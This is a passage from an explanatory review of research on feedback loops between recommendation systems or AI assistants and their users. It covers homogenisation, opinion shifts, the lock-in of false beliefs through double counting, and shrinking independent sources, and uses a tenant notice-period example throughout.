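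People can check many of an assistant's answers elsewhere, which is a large advantage over predictive policing. Police have no complete record of crime to consult. "There is only reported crime data", Phillip Goff of the Center for Policing Equity told The Markup. The notice period, by contrast, is written in a statute, and a developer who reads it doesn't need to estimate how many tenants would have objected if the assistant had never answered them. Nobody can look up whether a user should take a job, so for that kind of advice the developer depends on reports about as much as the police do.

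## Recommendation systems that learn from choices they influenced

A recommendation system chooses which videos, songs or products to show people, and learns from what they click, play or buy. Its data have the same weakness as records of crimes that officers find on patrol, because people can only click on what the system shows them. Recommendations may also change what people like. This change is harder to detect than a wrong notice period, because a developer can check a notice period against a statute but has no similar standard for tastes.

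Biased records can make a user's taste appear to have changed when it hasn't. Suppose a music service offers a listener 90 jazz songs and 10 folk songs. The listener likes both genres equally and plays half of each, so the service records 45 jazz plays and 5 folk plays. The listener then appears to strongly prefer jazz. The developer can correct this by dividing plays by offers, which gives 50% for both genres. Ensign and colleagues similarly weighted crimes by how often officers visited.

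Now suppose months of jazz recommendations have changed the listener's taste, and they play 60% of the jazz they are offered but only 30% of the folk. Dividing plays by offers measures their present taste correctly but doesn't show that the service helped to produce it. To find out, the developer needs a record of the listener's earlier taste, or a similar group of listeners who received other recommendations. The developer must then decide whether anything needs fixing, since the listener may be glad to have discovered jazz.

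The same distinction applies to an assistant's users. A developer can ask tenants what they expected and learn a figure they had kept to themselves, but asking can't recover a figure that the assistant's answer has already replaced.

### Simulated users whose tastes never change

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated users with fixed tastes, so any change in behaviour had to come from what the system showed them. In each simulation, 100 users repeatedly chose one item from a ranked list and never chose the same item twice. Each item had a fixed value to each user, who could foresee about 98% of it on average. The user picked the item with the highest score:

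score = (value the user can foresee) × (position in the list)^−0.8

The second factor reflects people's tendency to click on items near the top. An item in second place needs to be worth 1.7 times as much as the top item for the user to choose it, and an item in tenth place 6.3 times as much.

The researchers compared six ways of ranking the items. One ranked them by overall popularity, one by their attributes, and one by what the user's friends had chosen. Another used matrix factorisation, which infers hidden traits of users and items from past choices. The last two were a random order and an ideal order based on the true values. In one version, the system trained once, after 50 rounds, and ran for another 50. In the other, it started training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

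People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so similarity alone isn't a problem. Chaney and colleagues therefore measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar other user, and compared this with the overlap under the ideal ranking. When the systems were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they were retrained repeatedly, the overlap rose above the ideal level and kept growing for every system except the random one, but users did not get correspondingly more value from their choices. The users who got the least value generally had the most excess overlap.

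Knowing their own tastes almost perfectly did not protect these users, because they rarely chose a good item that was far down the list. Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting the data to account for the system's influence. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, this made users' choices less alike and more valuable to them. But the simulation assumed fixed tastes, which are the kind that weighting can recover.

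### Why the usual test can favour the wrong system

Developers often test new recommendation systems on *held-out data*, which are recorded choices that they kept out of training, and pick the system that predicts those choices best. But if people made those choices while using an older system, the test favours new systems that resemble the older one.

For example, suppose the old system put a thriller first and a documentary tenth. Under the rule above, a viewer who would have enjoyed the documentary three times as much still picks the thriller, because the tenth item needs 6.3 times the value of the first to be chosen. A new system that also ranks the thriller first will predict this choice correctly. One that ranks the documentary first will seem to have made a mistake, even though the viewer would have enjoyed the documentary more.

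Chaney and colleagues point out that this may affect public research data. MovieLens, a research website whose data many researchers use to test recommendation systems, recommends films by finding patterns in users' past choices. Systems that work similarly will probably get inflated scores when tested on its data. Chaney and colleagues advise developers to record what the system recommended alongside what people chose, because without that record nobody can later separate the influence of the recommendations from that of people's own preferences.

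A developer who tested a new assistant on answers that past users had accepted would have the same problem. The assistant would score well for answering "30 days" if those users had received that answer, much as retraining confirms a performatively stable model whether or not it is good.

### More variety for each person, less for everyone together

Recommendations can make each person's choices more varied while making the population's choices less varied. Suppose four shoppers buy eight things each. At first, each has a different favourite and buys it seven times, plus one other product once. A system's recommendations then lead each shopper to buy tea four times and coffee four times.

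| | Each shopper's purchases | Total sales of tea, coffee, rice and soap |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 of one product, 1 of another | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| After | 4 tea, 4 coffee | 16, 16, 0, 0 |

Researchers often measure such changes with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when they are concentrated on a few products. In this example, it falls from 0.375 to 0 for each shopper but rises from 0 to 0.5 for the group.

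Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, found this pattern in a simulation based on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. For each purchase, a simulated shopper either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The researchers varied the share of purchases made from the list (the "adoption rate") and retrained the system every month for two simulated years.

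At the end, shoppers who always followed recommendations spread their purchases more evenly than shoppers who never did. Their individual Gini coefficient was 11% to 35% lower, depending on the system. But with most systems, total sales were more concentrated. With one system, LightGCN, the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases more than doubled.

The exception was NeuMF, which also predicted purchases most accurately. With full adoption, total sales were about as diverse as with none, and shoppers' purchases overlapped up to a third less. So a feedback loop does not always make people more alike, and a developer may be able to avoid that effect without giving up accuracy.

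*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reconsidered the pattern, adding listening histories from the music service Last.fm and following the simulated users over time. In the Amazon data, sales again became more concentrated as adoption rose. With one system, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.95. On Last.fm, individual listening became much more even, while collective diversity changed little.

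But at any given adoption rate, individual diversity fell over the months, on both services and with every system. Both results can hold if, for example, people who follow many recommendations start with a diversity score of 80 and fall to 60, while people who follow few start at 60 and fall to 40. A comparison at the end would make recommendations seem good for diversity, even though both groups' choices had narrowed. A developer who compares heavy and light users of an assistant at only one moment could miss a change that affects both.

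The narrowing may not be entirely due to recommendations, though, since it occurred at every adoption rate in the simulation, including zero. Even when simulated users chose independently, 40% of their options were things they had often chosen before, so habit alone could narrow their choices. Recommended purchases could also become habits this way, so the simulation doesn't separate a biased record of users' tastes from a change in the tastes themselves.

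The individual Gini coefficient is also limited because it measures only how evenly people divide their choices among things they have already tried. On Last.fm, one system lowered it mainly by redistributing listeners' attention among artists they already knew, which Barlacchi and colleagues caution is not real exploration.

### Users who hold back

People can also resist a recommendation system by ignoring some of what it offers. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that content affects their opinions and who limit how much they consume. Like users who push back, these people act against the system's influence, but they don't tell the system what is wrong.

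In the model, an opinion *x* lies between −1 (against some proposal) and +1 (in favour). After a person clicks on a recommendation *u*, their new opinion is

*x*ₖ = *αx*₀ + *βx*ₖ₋₁ + (1 − *α* − *β*)*u*

where *x*₀ is their original opinion and *x*ₖ₋₁ is their latest one. The constants *α* and *β* set the weight of each. In the researchers' main numerical example, *α* is 0.25 and *β* is 0.2, so each click gives the recommendation 55% of the weight. If the person doesn't click, only the original and latest opinions count, and the opinion moves back towards where it started.

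Suppose a person starts at −1 and the system always recommends content at +1. The person can click every time, gradually click less until they stop, or adapt their clicking to how far their opinion has moved. An adaptive user checks their opinion after every eight recommendations and clicks less in the next eight if it has moved too far. In the table, the adaptive user tolerates a shift of 0.1 and cuts three clicks whenever the shift is larger. The benefit gives equal weight to enjoying content (1 point per click, averaged over all recommendations) and staying close to the original opinion.

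| What the user does | Recommendations followed in the long run | Opinion in the long run | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clicks | 8 in 8 | 0.375 | −0.19 |
| Gradually stops | 0 in 8 | −1 | 0 |
| Adapts | 2 in 8 | −0.99 at each check | 0.12 |

A user who always clicks moves from firm opposition to mild support. A user who stops clicking avoids this shift but gives up all the content. The adaptive user keeps a quarter of the content and does best here. Holding back may not be worthwhile for people who care more about content than about keeping their opinion. With these numbers, always clicking is better than stopping altogether once enjoyment gets more than about 58% of the weight.

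The adaptive user has less control than it seems, because their opinion still swings to about 0.32 after the two clicks and returns only during the six recommendations they ignore. A vote or purchase made before it returns would reflect the system's influence. The platform also earns less from users who withhold clicks, so it has little commercial reason to help them.

The strategy depends on two assumptions that may fail for an assistant's users. First, people must remember their original opinion to tell how far they have moved, which a tenant can't do after forgetting they ever believed "60 days". Second, people must return to their original opinion when they stop consuming content. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh attribute this return to outside influences. A tenant who stops using the assistant will recover the right figure only if another source supplies it.

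Even when holding back works, it protects only the user who holds back. In the small model of pushback, holding back lowers the assistant's influence, *a*, but doesn't change the assistant's belief, *m*. Other users get the same answer as before, and the developer sees only that somebody uses the product less.

### What a short experiment can rule out

Experiments with real people have found smaller effects on opinion than these models might suggest. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on a copy of YouTube built for the research. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from recommendations taken from YouTube. Some participants were always offered three videos out of four on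 the same political side as the one they had just watched, while others were offered two from each side.

Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But after an average of 23 minutes of viewing, opinions had barely changed. Most of the effects on opinion were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In the fourth experiment, sequences of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than sequences that stayed equally extreme.

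The experiments could reliably detect average effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study, so they are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on these two issues. But they tested only a modest change in viewing, since 6 to 12 percentage points of four videos is a quarter to half of one video per person. They also compared slanted recommendations with balanced ones, not with no recommendations.

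They also can't show what happens over months. Suppose each session shifts opinion by 0.02, which most of the experiments would probably have missed. If the shifts added up in full, 25 sessions would move a person halfway across the scale. If half of the accumulated shift faded before each new session, the total would never exceed 0.04. Surveys taken right after one session would give the same result in both cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

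A longer experiment did find a change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of the social network X to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023. One feed used X's algorithm, which adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The other showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made political views more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's views normally differ). For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other side did not change. The study lasted only seven weeks and covered one platform at one time,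 but it shows that recommendations can affect opinions as well as clicks.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when researchers turned the algorithm off. However, the algorithmic feed was X's default and people had to choose the chronological one, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

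An experiment that removes a system's influence can therefore find no effect even if the system changed people's views earlier. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, opinions return to their starting point once people stop clicking, but on X, users were still following the same accounts. An assistant's answers can also persist. If tenants have copied "30 days" into template letters and leaflets, they will keep seeing the figure after the developer corrects the assistant.

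## One assistant and many users: when a false belief becomes fixed

Suppose a tenant finds an old leaflet that gives the notice period as 30 days and mentions the figure to an assistant. The developer trains the next version on this conversation, among others, and the assistant begins telling other tenants "30 days". They repeat the figure in their own conversations, and the developer trains on those too. When the first tenant asks again, the assistant gives the same figure more confidently. The tenant takes this as confirmation, though the leaflet is still the only evidence for what many people now believe.

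*Double counting* means treating the same evidence as new each time it comes back. Users do this when they treat the assistant as an independent source, although it learned from them. The developer also does it by treating users' statements as independent evidence, although the assistant influenced them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this can lead to *lock-in*, where a belief persists across a whole population even against new evidence. They support the argument with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

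### A model of mutual trust

In the model, one assistant and *N* − 1 users estimate an unknown number, such as the notice period. In every round, each gets a new clue, for example a friend's recollection. The clues are right on average, but each contains a random error.

Everyone keeps two beliefs. The *private belief* is the average of their own clues. The *aggregate belief* combines this average with what they hear from others. Other people see only the aggregate belief, so they can't tell new evidence in it from evidence they have already counted.

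Each belief has a mean (the best estimate) and a precision (how certain it is). Ten equally good clues give ten times the precision of one. Let *μ*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ be the mean and precision of agent *i*'s private belief, and *ν*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ those of the aggregate belief. The trust *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that *i* gives to *j*'s stated precision. The update rules are

*q*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *p*ᵢ(*t*+1) + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ(*t*)

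*ν*ᵢ(*t*+1) = [ *p*ᵢ(*t*+1) *μ*ᵢ(*t*+1) + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ(*t*) *ν*ⱼ(*t*) ] ÷ *q*ᵢ(*t*+1)

Suppose a tenant has ten clues that average 50 days. The assistant's belief is 30 days with a precision of 200, and the tenant's trust in it is 0.1, so the tenant counts that belief as 20 clues. The tenant's new estimate is (10 × 50 + 20 × 30) ÷ 30, or about 37 days, with a precision of 30. This update would be sensible if none of the assistant's belief came from the tenant.

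All the trust values together form the *trust matrix*. With one assistant and users who don't talk to each other, it has only two values that are not zero:

| Who is updating | Trust in the assistant | Trust in each user |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | – | *λ*₁ |
| Each user | *λ*₂ | 0 |

Here *λ*₁ represents how strongly the assistant learns from each user, and *λ*₂ how far each user relies on the assistant.

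### The threshold

Suppose a clue has a weight of 1 in the assistant's belief. Each user who hears from the assistant adds *λ*₂ of it to their own belief. The assistant then hears the clue back from all *N* − 1 users and gives each of them a weight of *λ*₁, which adds (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ to its own belief. The weight added by this double counting shrinks with each round trip if the product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

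The threshold is therefore

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ = 1

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's belief approaches the truth if the product is at most 1, and that this has zero probability of happening if the product is above 1. (The theorem as printed refers to private beliefs, which always approach the truth, but the proof concerns aggregate beliefs.) With 100 users and one assistant, mutual trust of 0.1 puts the product exactly at the threshold, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

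| Mutual trust | Weight of the echo after 1 round trip | After 10 | After 50 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | Beliefs approach the truth |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Beliefs approach the truth, but with too much confidence |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | 13,781 | Beliefs settle on a false value |

New clues can't compensate for this growth, because they arrive at a steady rate. After 100 rounds a tenant has 100 clues of their own, ten times as many as after 10 rounds. But with trust of 0.11, the precision of their aggregate belief has grown almost 20,000-fold. The tenant's own clues make up 23% of the weight in the belief after 10 rounds, 0.7% after 50 and 0.01% after 100. With trust of 0.09, this share levels off at about 17%. (These figures assume that the assistant collects clues at the same rate as each user.)

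The tenants also become far too confident. After 100 rounds at 0.11, each is as certain as if they had seen about 830,000 separate clues, although the tenants and the assistant together have collected only 10,100.

### How wrong the fixed belief is

The theorem shows that the belief never becomes exactly right, but it doesn't give the size of the error. Just above the threshold, the error would usually be tiny. With trust of 0.11, each clue ends up with about 9% less influence than a clue from the round before, so many early clues still count. Their errors partly cancel out, and the final belief is about as accurate as the average of 1,270 independent clues. If single clues were typically off by 10 days, the population would settle on a figure off by about 0.3 days. With more trust, beliefs freeze sooner and on fewer clues, so the error is larger.

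Lock-in is much more harmful when the truth changes. Suppose the law requires 30 days' notice for the first 50 rounds and 60 days after that. At a trust of 0.11, the clues from all later rounds combined get less than 1% of the weight. The tenants would settle on about 30.3 days, even though every new clue pointed to 60. At a trust of 0.09, they would eventually reach 60.

Few tenants in the model would object to the old figure. A tenant whose latest clue suggests 60 days still believes the figure is 30 after combining that clue with everything else, and the assistant sees only this combined belief.

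### Whether anyone discounts repeated evidence

The model assumes that neither users nor the assistant notice when their own evidence comes back to them. Both could in principle give less weight to reports that share a source. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether an instruction can make language models do this. The models were given puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that gave three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how far reports from the same source shared errors and told the models the exact figures, so the right answer to each puzzle could be calculated.

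Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, but only one if they are copies. In the intermediate cases, they were worth 1.7 or 1.3 independent reports. The models were told to count each source only once, which is right only for copies. When errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule in all 744 puzzles, and their answers got worse. The rule also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse in that case, but improved them by about the same amount when the reports were copies.

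Telling the assistant to always ignore repetition can make it discard real evidence. If three tenants each read the statute, three reports of "60 days" are stronger evidence than one, even if all three tenants also use the assistant. To weight the reports correctly, the assistant needs to know where each came from.

When an assistant knows which reports repeat earlier ones, training can help a lot. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on chains of reports labelled as either new observations or repetitions of earlier ones. After ordinary training on the right probabilities, eight repetitions of old evidence shifted a model's belief by an amount equivalent to a move from 50% to about 73%. The new method also trained the models to keep their answer when a report added nothing new, which cut the shift by about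 90%. The models still responded to new evidence, and did so more accurately in most tests.

The improvement also appeared in a simulated feedback loop, where a more confident model caused simulated people to repeat its claims more often. But much of the improvement came from the labels. A tenant who types "it's 30 days" does not include the claim's history, and Huang and colleagues treat finding that history as a separate problem.

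### Whether trust stays the same as the population grows

If trust stays fixed, a larger population makes lock-in more likely. For a million users, mutual trust of 0.001 would be enough to reach the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that this doesn't make lock-in automatic, because people give less weight to each individual in a larger group. They suggest that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends.

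The threshold for lock-in depends heavily on how the assistant combines users' beliefs. If it averages them, each user gets a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the product reduces to *λ*₂, and the threshold doesn't depend on the number of users. Lock-in would then require *λ*₂ above 1, meaning that users give the assistant's evidence more weight than equally precise evidence of their own. This may happen on subjects they know nothing about, but it is a much stronger condition than a trust of 0.1.

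Nobody knows which case is closer to real training. An assistant's developer doesn't add up precisions, and most conversations don't reveal how certain the user is. The threshold shows what could happen under stated assumptions, but nobody can yet calculate which side of it a real assistant is on.

Trust can also change over time or differ between users. Qiu and colleagues extend their result to these cases, as long as trust changes slowly and the sum of *λ*₁*λ*₂ over all users stays above 1 by some margin. If users learn about errors and trust the assistant less, the sum may fall below 1. But in the persuasion experiments, people grew warier of a bad advisor only if they saw the true answers.

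### What outside checks can change

The model includes some independent evidence, since every user gets a new clue in every round, but it leaves out checks that settle a question outright. For example, a tenant who reads the statute doesn't need to weigh it against thousands of repetitions of the same belief. Qiu and colleagues name fact-checking as one force against lock-in, along with abilities that AI models gain without learning from people. They leave open how these forces would interact with the feedback loop.

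The threshold formula shows roughly how many users would have to stop relying on the assistant to prevent lock-in. With 100 users and mutual trust of 0.11, each user who relies on it adds 0.0121 to the sum. If 18 of them ignore its answers, the other 82 add up to 0.99, just below the threshold. With mutual trust of 0.2, 75 of the 100 would have to ignore it. A modest number of independent users can therefore prevent lock-in when trust is slightly too high, but not when it is far above the threshold.

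### A different model of the same loop

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach a different result. In their model, each person gets only one clue, at the start. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of people they know and with the output of an AI system, which learns from an average of everyone's beliefs. Because the weights in each average sum to 1, confidence can't grow without limit. Everyone always ends up agreeing, and the question is how close their shared belief is to the average of all the original clues.

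Some people's clues can count too much in the AI's training. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as the minority, and people talk mostly within their own group. If the majority supplies more than 80% of the weight in the AI's training, the AI makes the final belief less accurate, and greater separation between the groups makes this worse.

The speed of retraining also matters. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether a developer could choose training weights that improve learning without knowing exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. A developer can do this with a range of weights if the system updates slowly enough, but practically no weights allow it if the system updates too fast, because it keeps training on beliefs it has just influenced.

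In this model, systems that specialise in one topic always improve on having no AI, and replacing them with a single general system makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. Each specialised system learns from people who have first-hand information about its topic, and those people also rely on it most. For notice periods, a specialised assistant might learn mainly from housing lawyers and advice centres.

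### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics were the quality of public debate since Donald Trump's first election, population decline, the Citizens United ruling on political spending, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. All four came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions.

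In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and chose the one that best matched its own view. The simulated people believed it was an expert, although it had learned its opinions from them. They then updated their beliefs according to how much they had been told to trust it.

Opinions converged on all four topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the ends are the most extreme opposing views, the groups finished near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, opinions began in two camps, averaging near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was around 0.9. The researchers report similar results in eight runs.

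The instructions may explain some of this. The simulated people were told to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which discouraged them from taking a middle position. The simulation also supplied no new evidence, so it can't show whether people would keep a belief that the evidence contradicted. Qiu and colleagues list this as a question for future simulations.

Language models are also an imperfect substitute for people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models changed their views more often but by smaller amounts than the participants did, and chose neutral positions too often. Most models did better when they started from a participant's actual opinion, but a 200-round simulation can start from real opinions only in the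 first round.

### Diversity in real conversations

To look for signs of the loop in real use, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They expected users' messages to become less diverse over time, especially after OpenAI replaced a model with a version trained on newer data.

They used a language model to extract short phrases, or "concepts", from the conversations and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both. The scale is logarithmic, so in a tree of a million concepts, a typical shared branch of 1,000 concepts would give a diversity score of about 0.5. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

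On these concepts, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. People may have used the two models for different tasks, but the researchers doubt that this explains the whole difference. When they included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups.

The results at version changes fit the hypothesis better. At all three changes with enough data, the trend in diversity turned downwards on the main measure. The results on other measures were mostly similar for two changes but mixed for the third. A sudden turn on the date of an update is better evidence than a gradual trend, because most other influences on users change gradually. However, a new version may also attract different users or suit different tasks.

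To rule out a change in who was using the site, the researchers followed some of the most active users, between 181 and 272 people depending on the measure. All six estimates suggested that diversity fell after updates, but only two were statistically significant:

| Measure of diversity | Direction after updates | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the tree, moral and political concepts (main measure) | Down | 0.07 |
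| Position in the tree, all concepts | Down | 0.50 |
| Position in the tree, without templated messages | Down | 0.35 |
| Depth in the tree | Down | 0.98 |
| Spread across topics | Down | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations | Down | 0.030 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if updates had no effect. A common correction for running six tests would require a value below about 0.008, and none of these is that low. The six measures also use many of the same conversations, so their matching directions are not six separate pieces of evidence. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the drops.

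Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) give another reason for caution. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, they followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024 and compared them with a larger version of WildChat. Individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits, while the population changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. WildChat contained unusually many heavy users and automated requests, and its records identify people only by a scrambled internet address, which is unreliable. A drop in diversity across the whole site could therefore come from a change in its users, and the test that follows individuals gave the weakest results.

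### Why less diversity is not proof of error

Even a clear fall in diversity would not show that people had come to believe something false. If tenants who thought the notice period was 30, 45 or 60 days all learn that it is 60, diversity disappears because they all now have the correct answer.

The WildChat measures also record what people talk about, not what they think about it. Two users who hold opposite views on gun control both mention "gun control", so the tree does not distinguish them. Similarly, a false figure could spread to every tenant without narrowing the range of topics.

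Loss of diversity can be a problem for other reasons. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review evidence that language models favour common styles, viewpoints and ways of reasoning, and that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals has become more uniform. They argue that groups solve problems better when their members think differently. A population with fewer viewpoints may also be slower to notice its mistakes, which is a reason to worry about future errors but doesn't show that people have already made any.

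### One turn of the loop with real people

Glickman and Sharot come closer to testing the loop directly. In one of their experiments, 50 people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. New participants then judged faces and saw the system's answer after each judgement. Their initial judgements were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials with the system and 61% in the last.

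The system seems to have exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. It showed a 3-point bias when trained on accurate labels with a 3-point bias added, but it chose "more sad" every time when trained on random labels with the same bias. If most tenants were guessing and slightly more guessed 30 days than 60, a system that learned this way might tell everyone "30 days".

This amplification doesn't require double counting, so the experiment supports the idea of a harmful loop more than it supports the trust threshold. The experiment also covered only one turn of the loop, since Glickman and Sharot did not train another system on the new participants' answers. The loop can also be beneficial, because people who interacted with an accurate system made better judgements.

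### Fewer places to check

People can check an assistant's answers only while other sources exist, and some of these may be shrinking because people now ask assistants instead. The clearest case is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research that found a 25% fall in activity within six months of ChatGPT's release, with the largest drops for the most widely used programming languages.

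Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 to see which kinds were disappearing. They had a language model rate the difficulty of a sample of 54,600. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The share of easy questions fell mainly on topics that the site had already covered heavily. Rarely covered topics, including OpenAI's own programming tools, made up a larger share of questions than before.

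This pattern is partly reassuring, because people continue to discuss new and difficult problems, where an assistant is most likely to fail. But easy answers can go out of date. If a popular programming tool changes and fewer people ask basic questions about it, fewer will post the new answer, and people and assistants will still find the old one in the archive.

On other sites, ChatGPT isn't always the cause of a decline, or there may be no decline at all. According to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), questions on a site for developers who work with the Ethereum blockchain fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about 3 hours to 13. But the cryptocurrency market also slumped in 2022 and 2023, and an earlier slump had cut the number of questions by 64% before ChatGPT existed. *Informational Help-Seeking on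 Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask for information with other communities. Posts rose by an estimated 5% after ChatGPT's launch, which could be due to chance, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4% over the main study period.

In the model by Qiu and colleagues, losing independent sources would not change the threshold, which depends only on trust and the number of users. It would make the fixed belief less accurate, because the population would have less evidence before it stopped responding to new evidence. It might also raise trust in the assistant, since a tenant with nowhere else to ask may have to rely on its answer.
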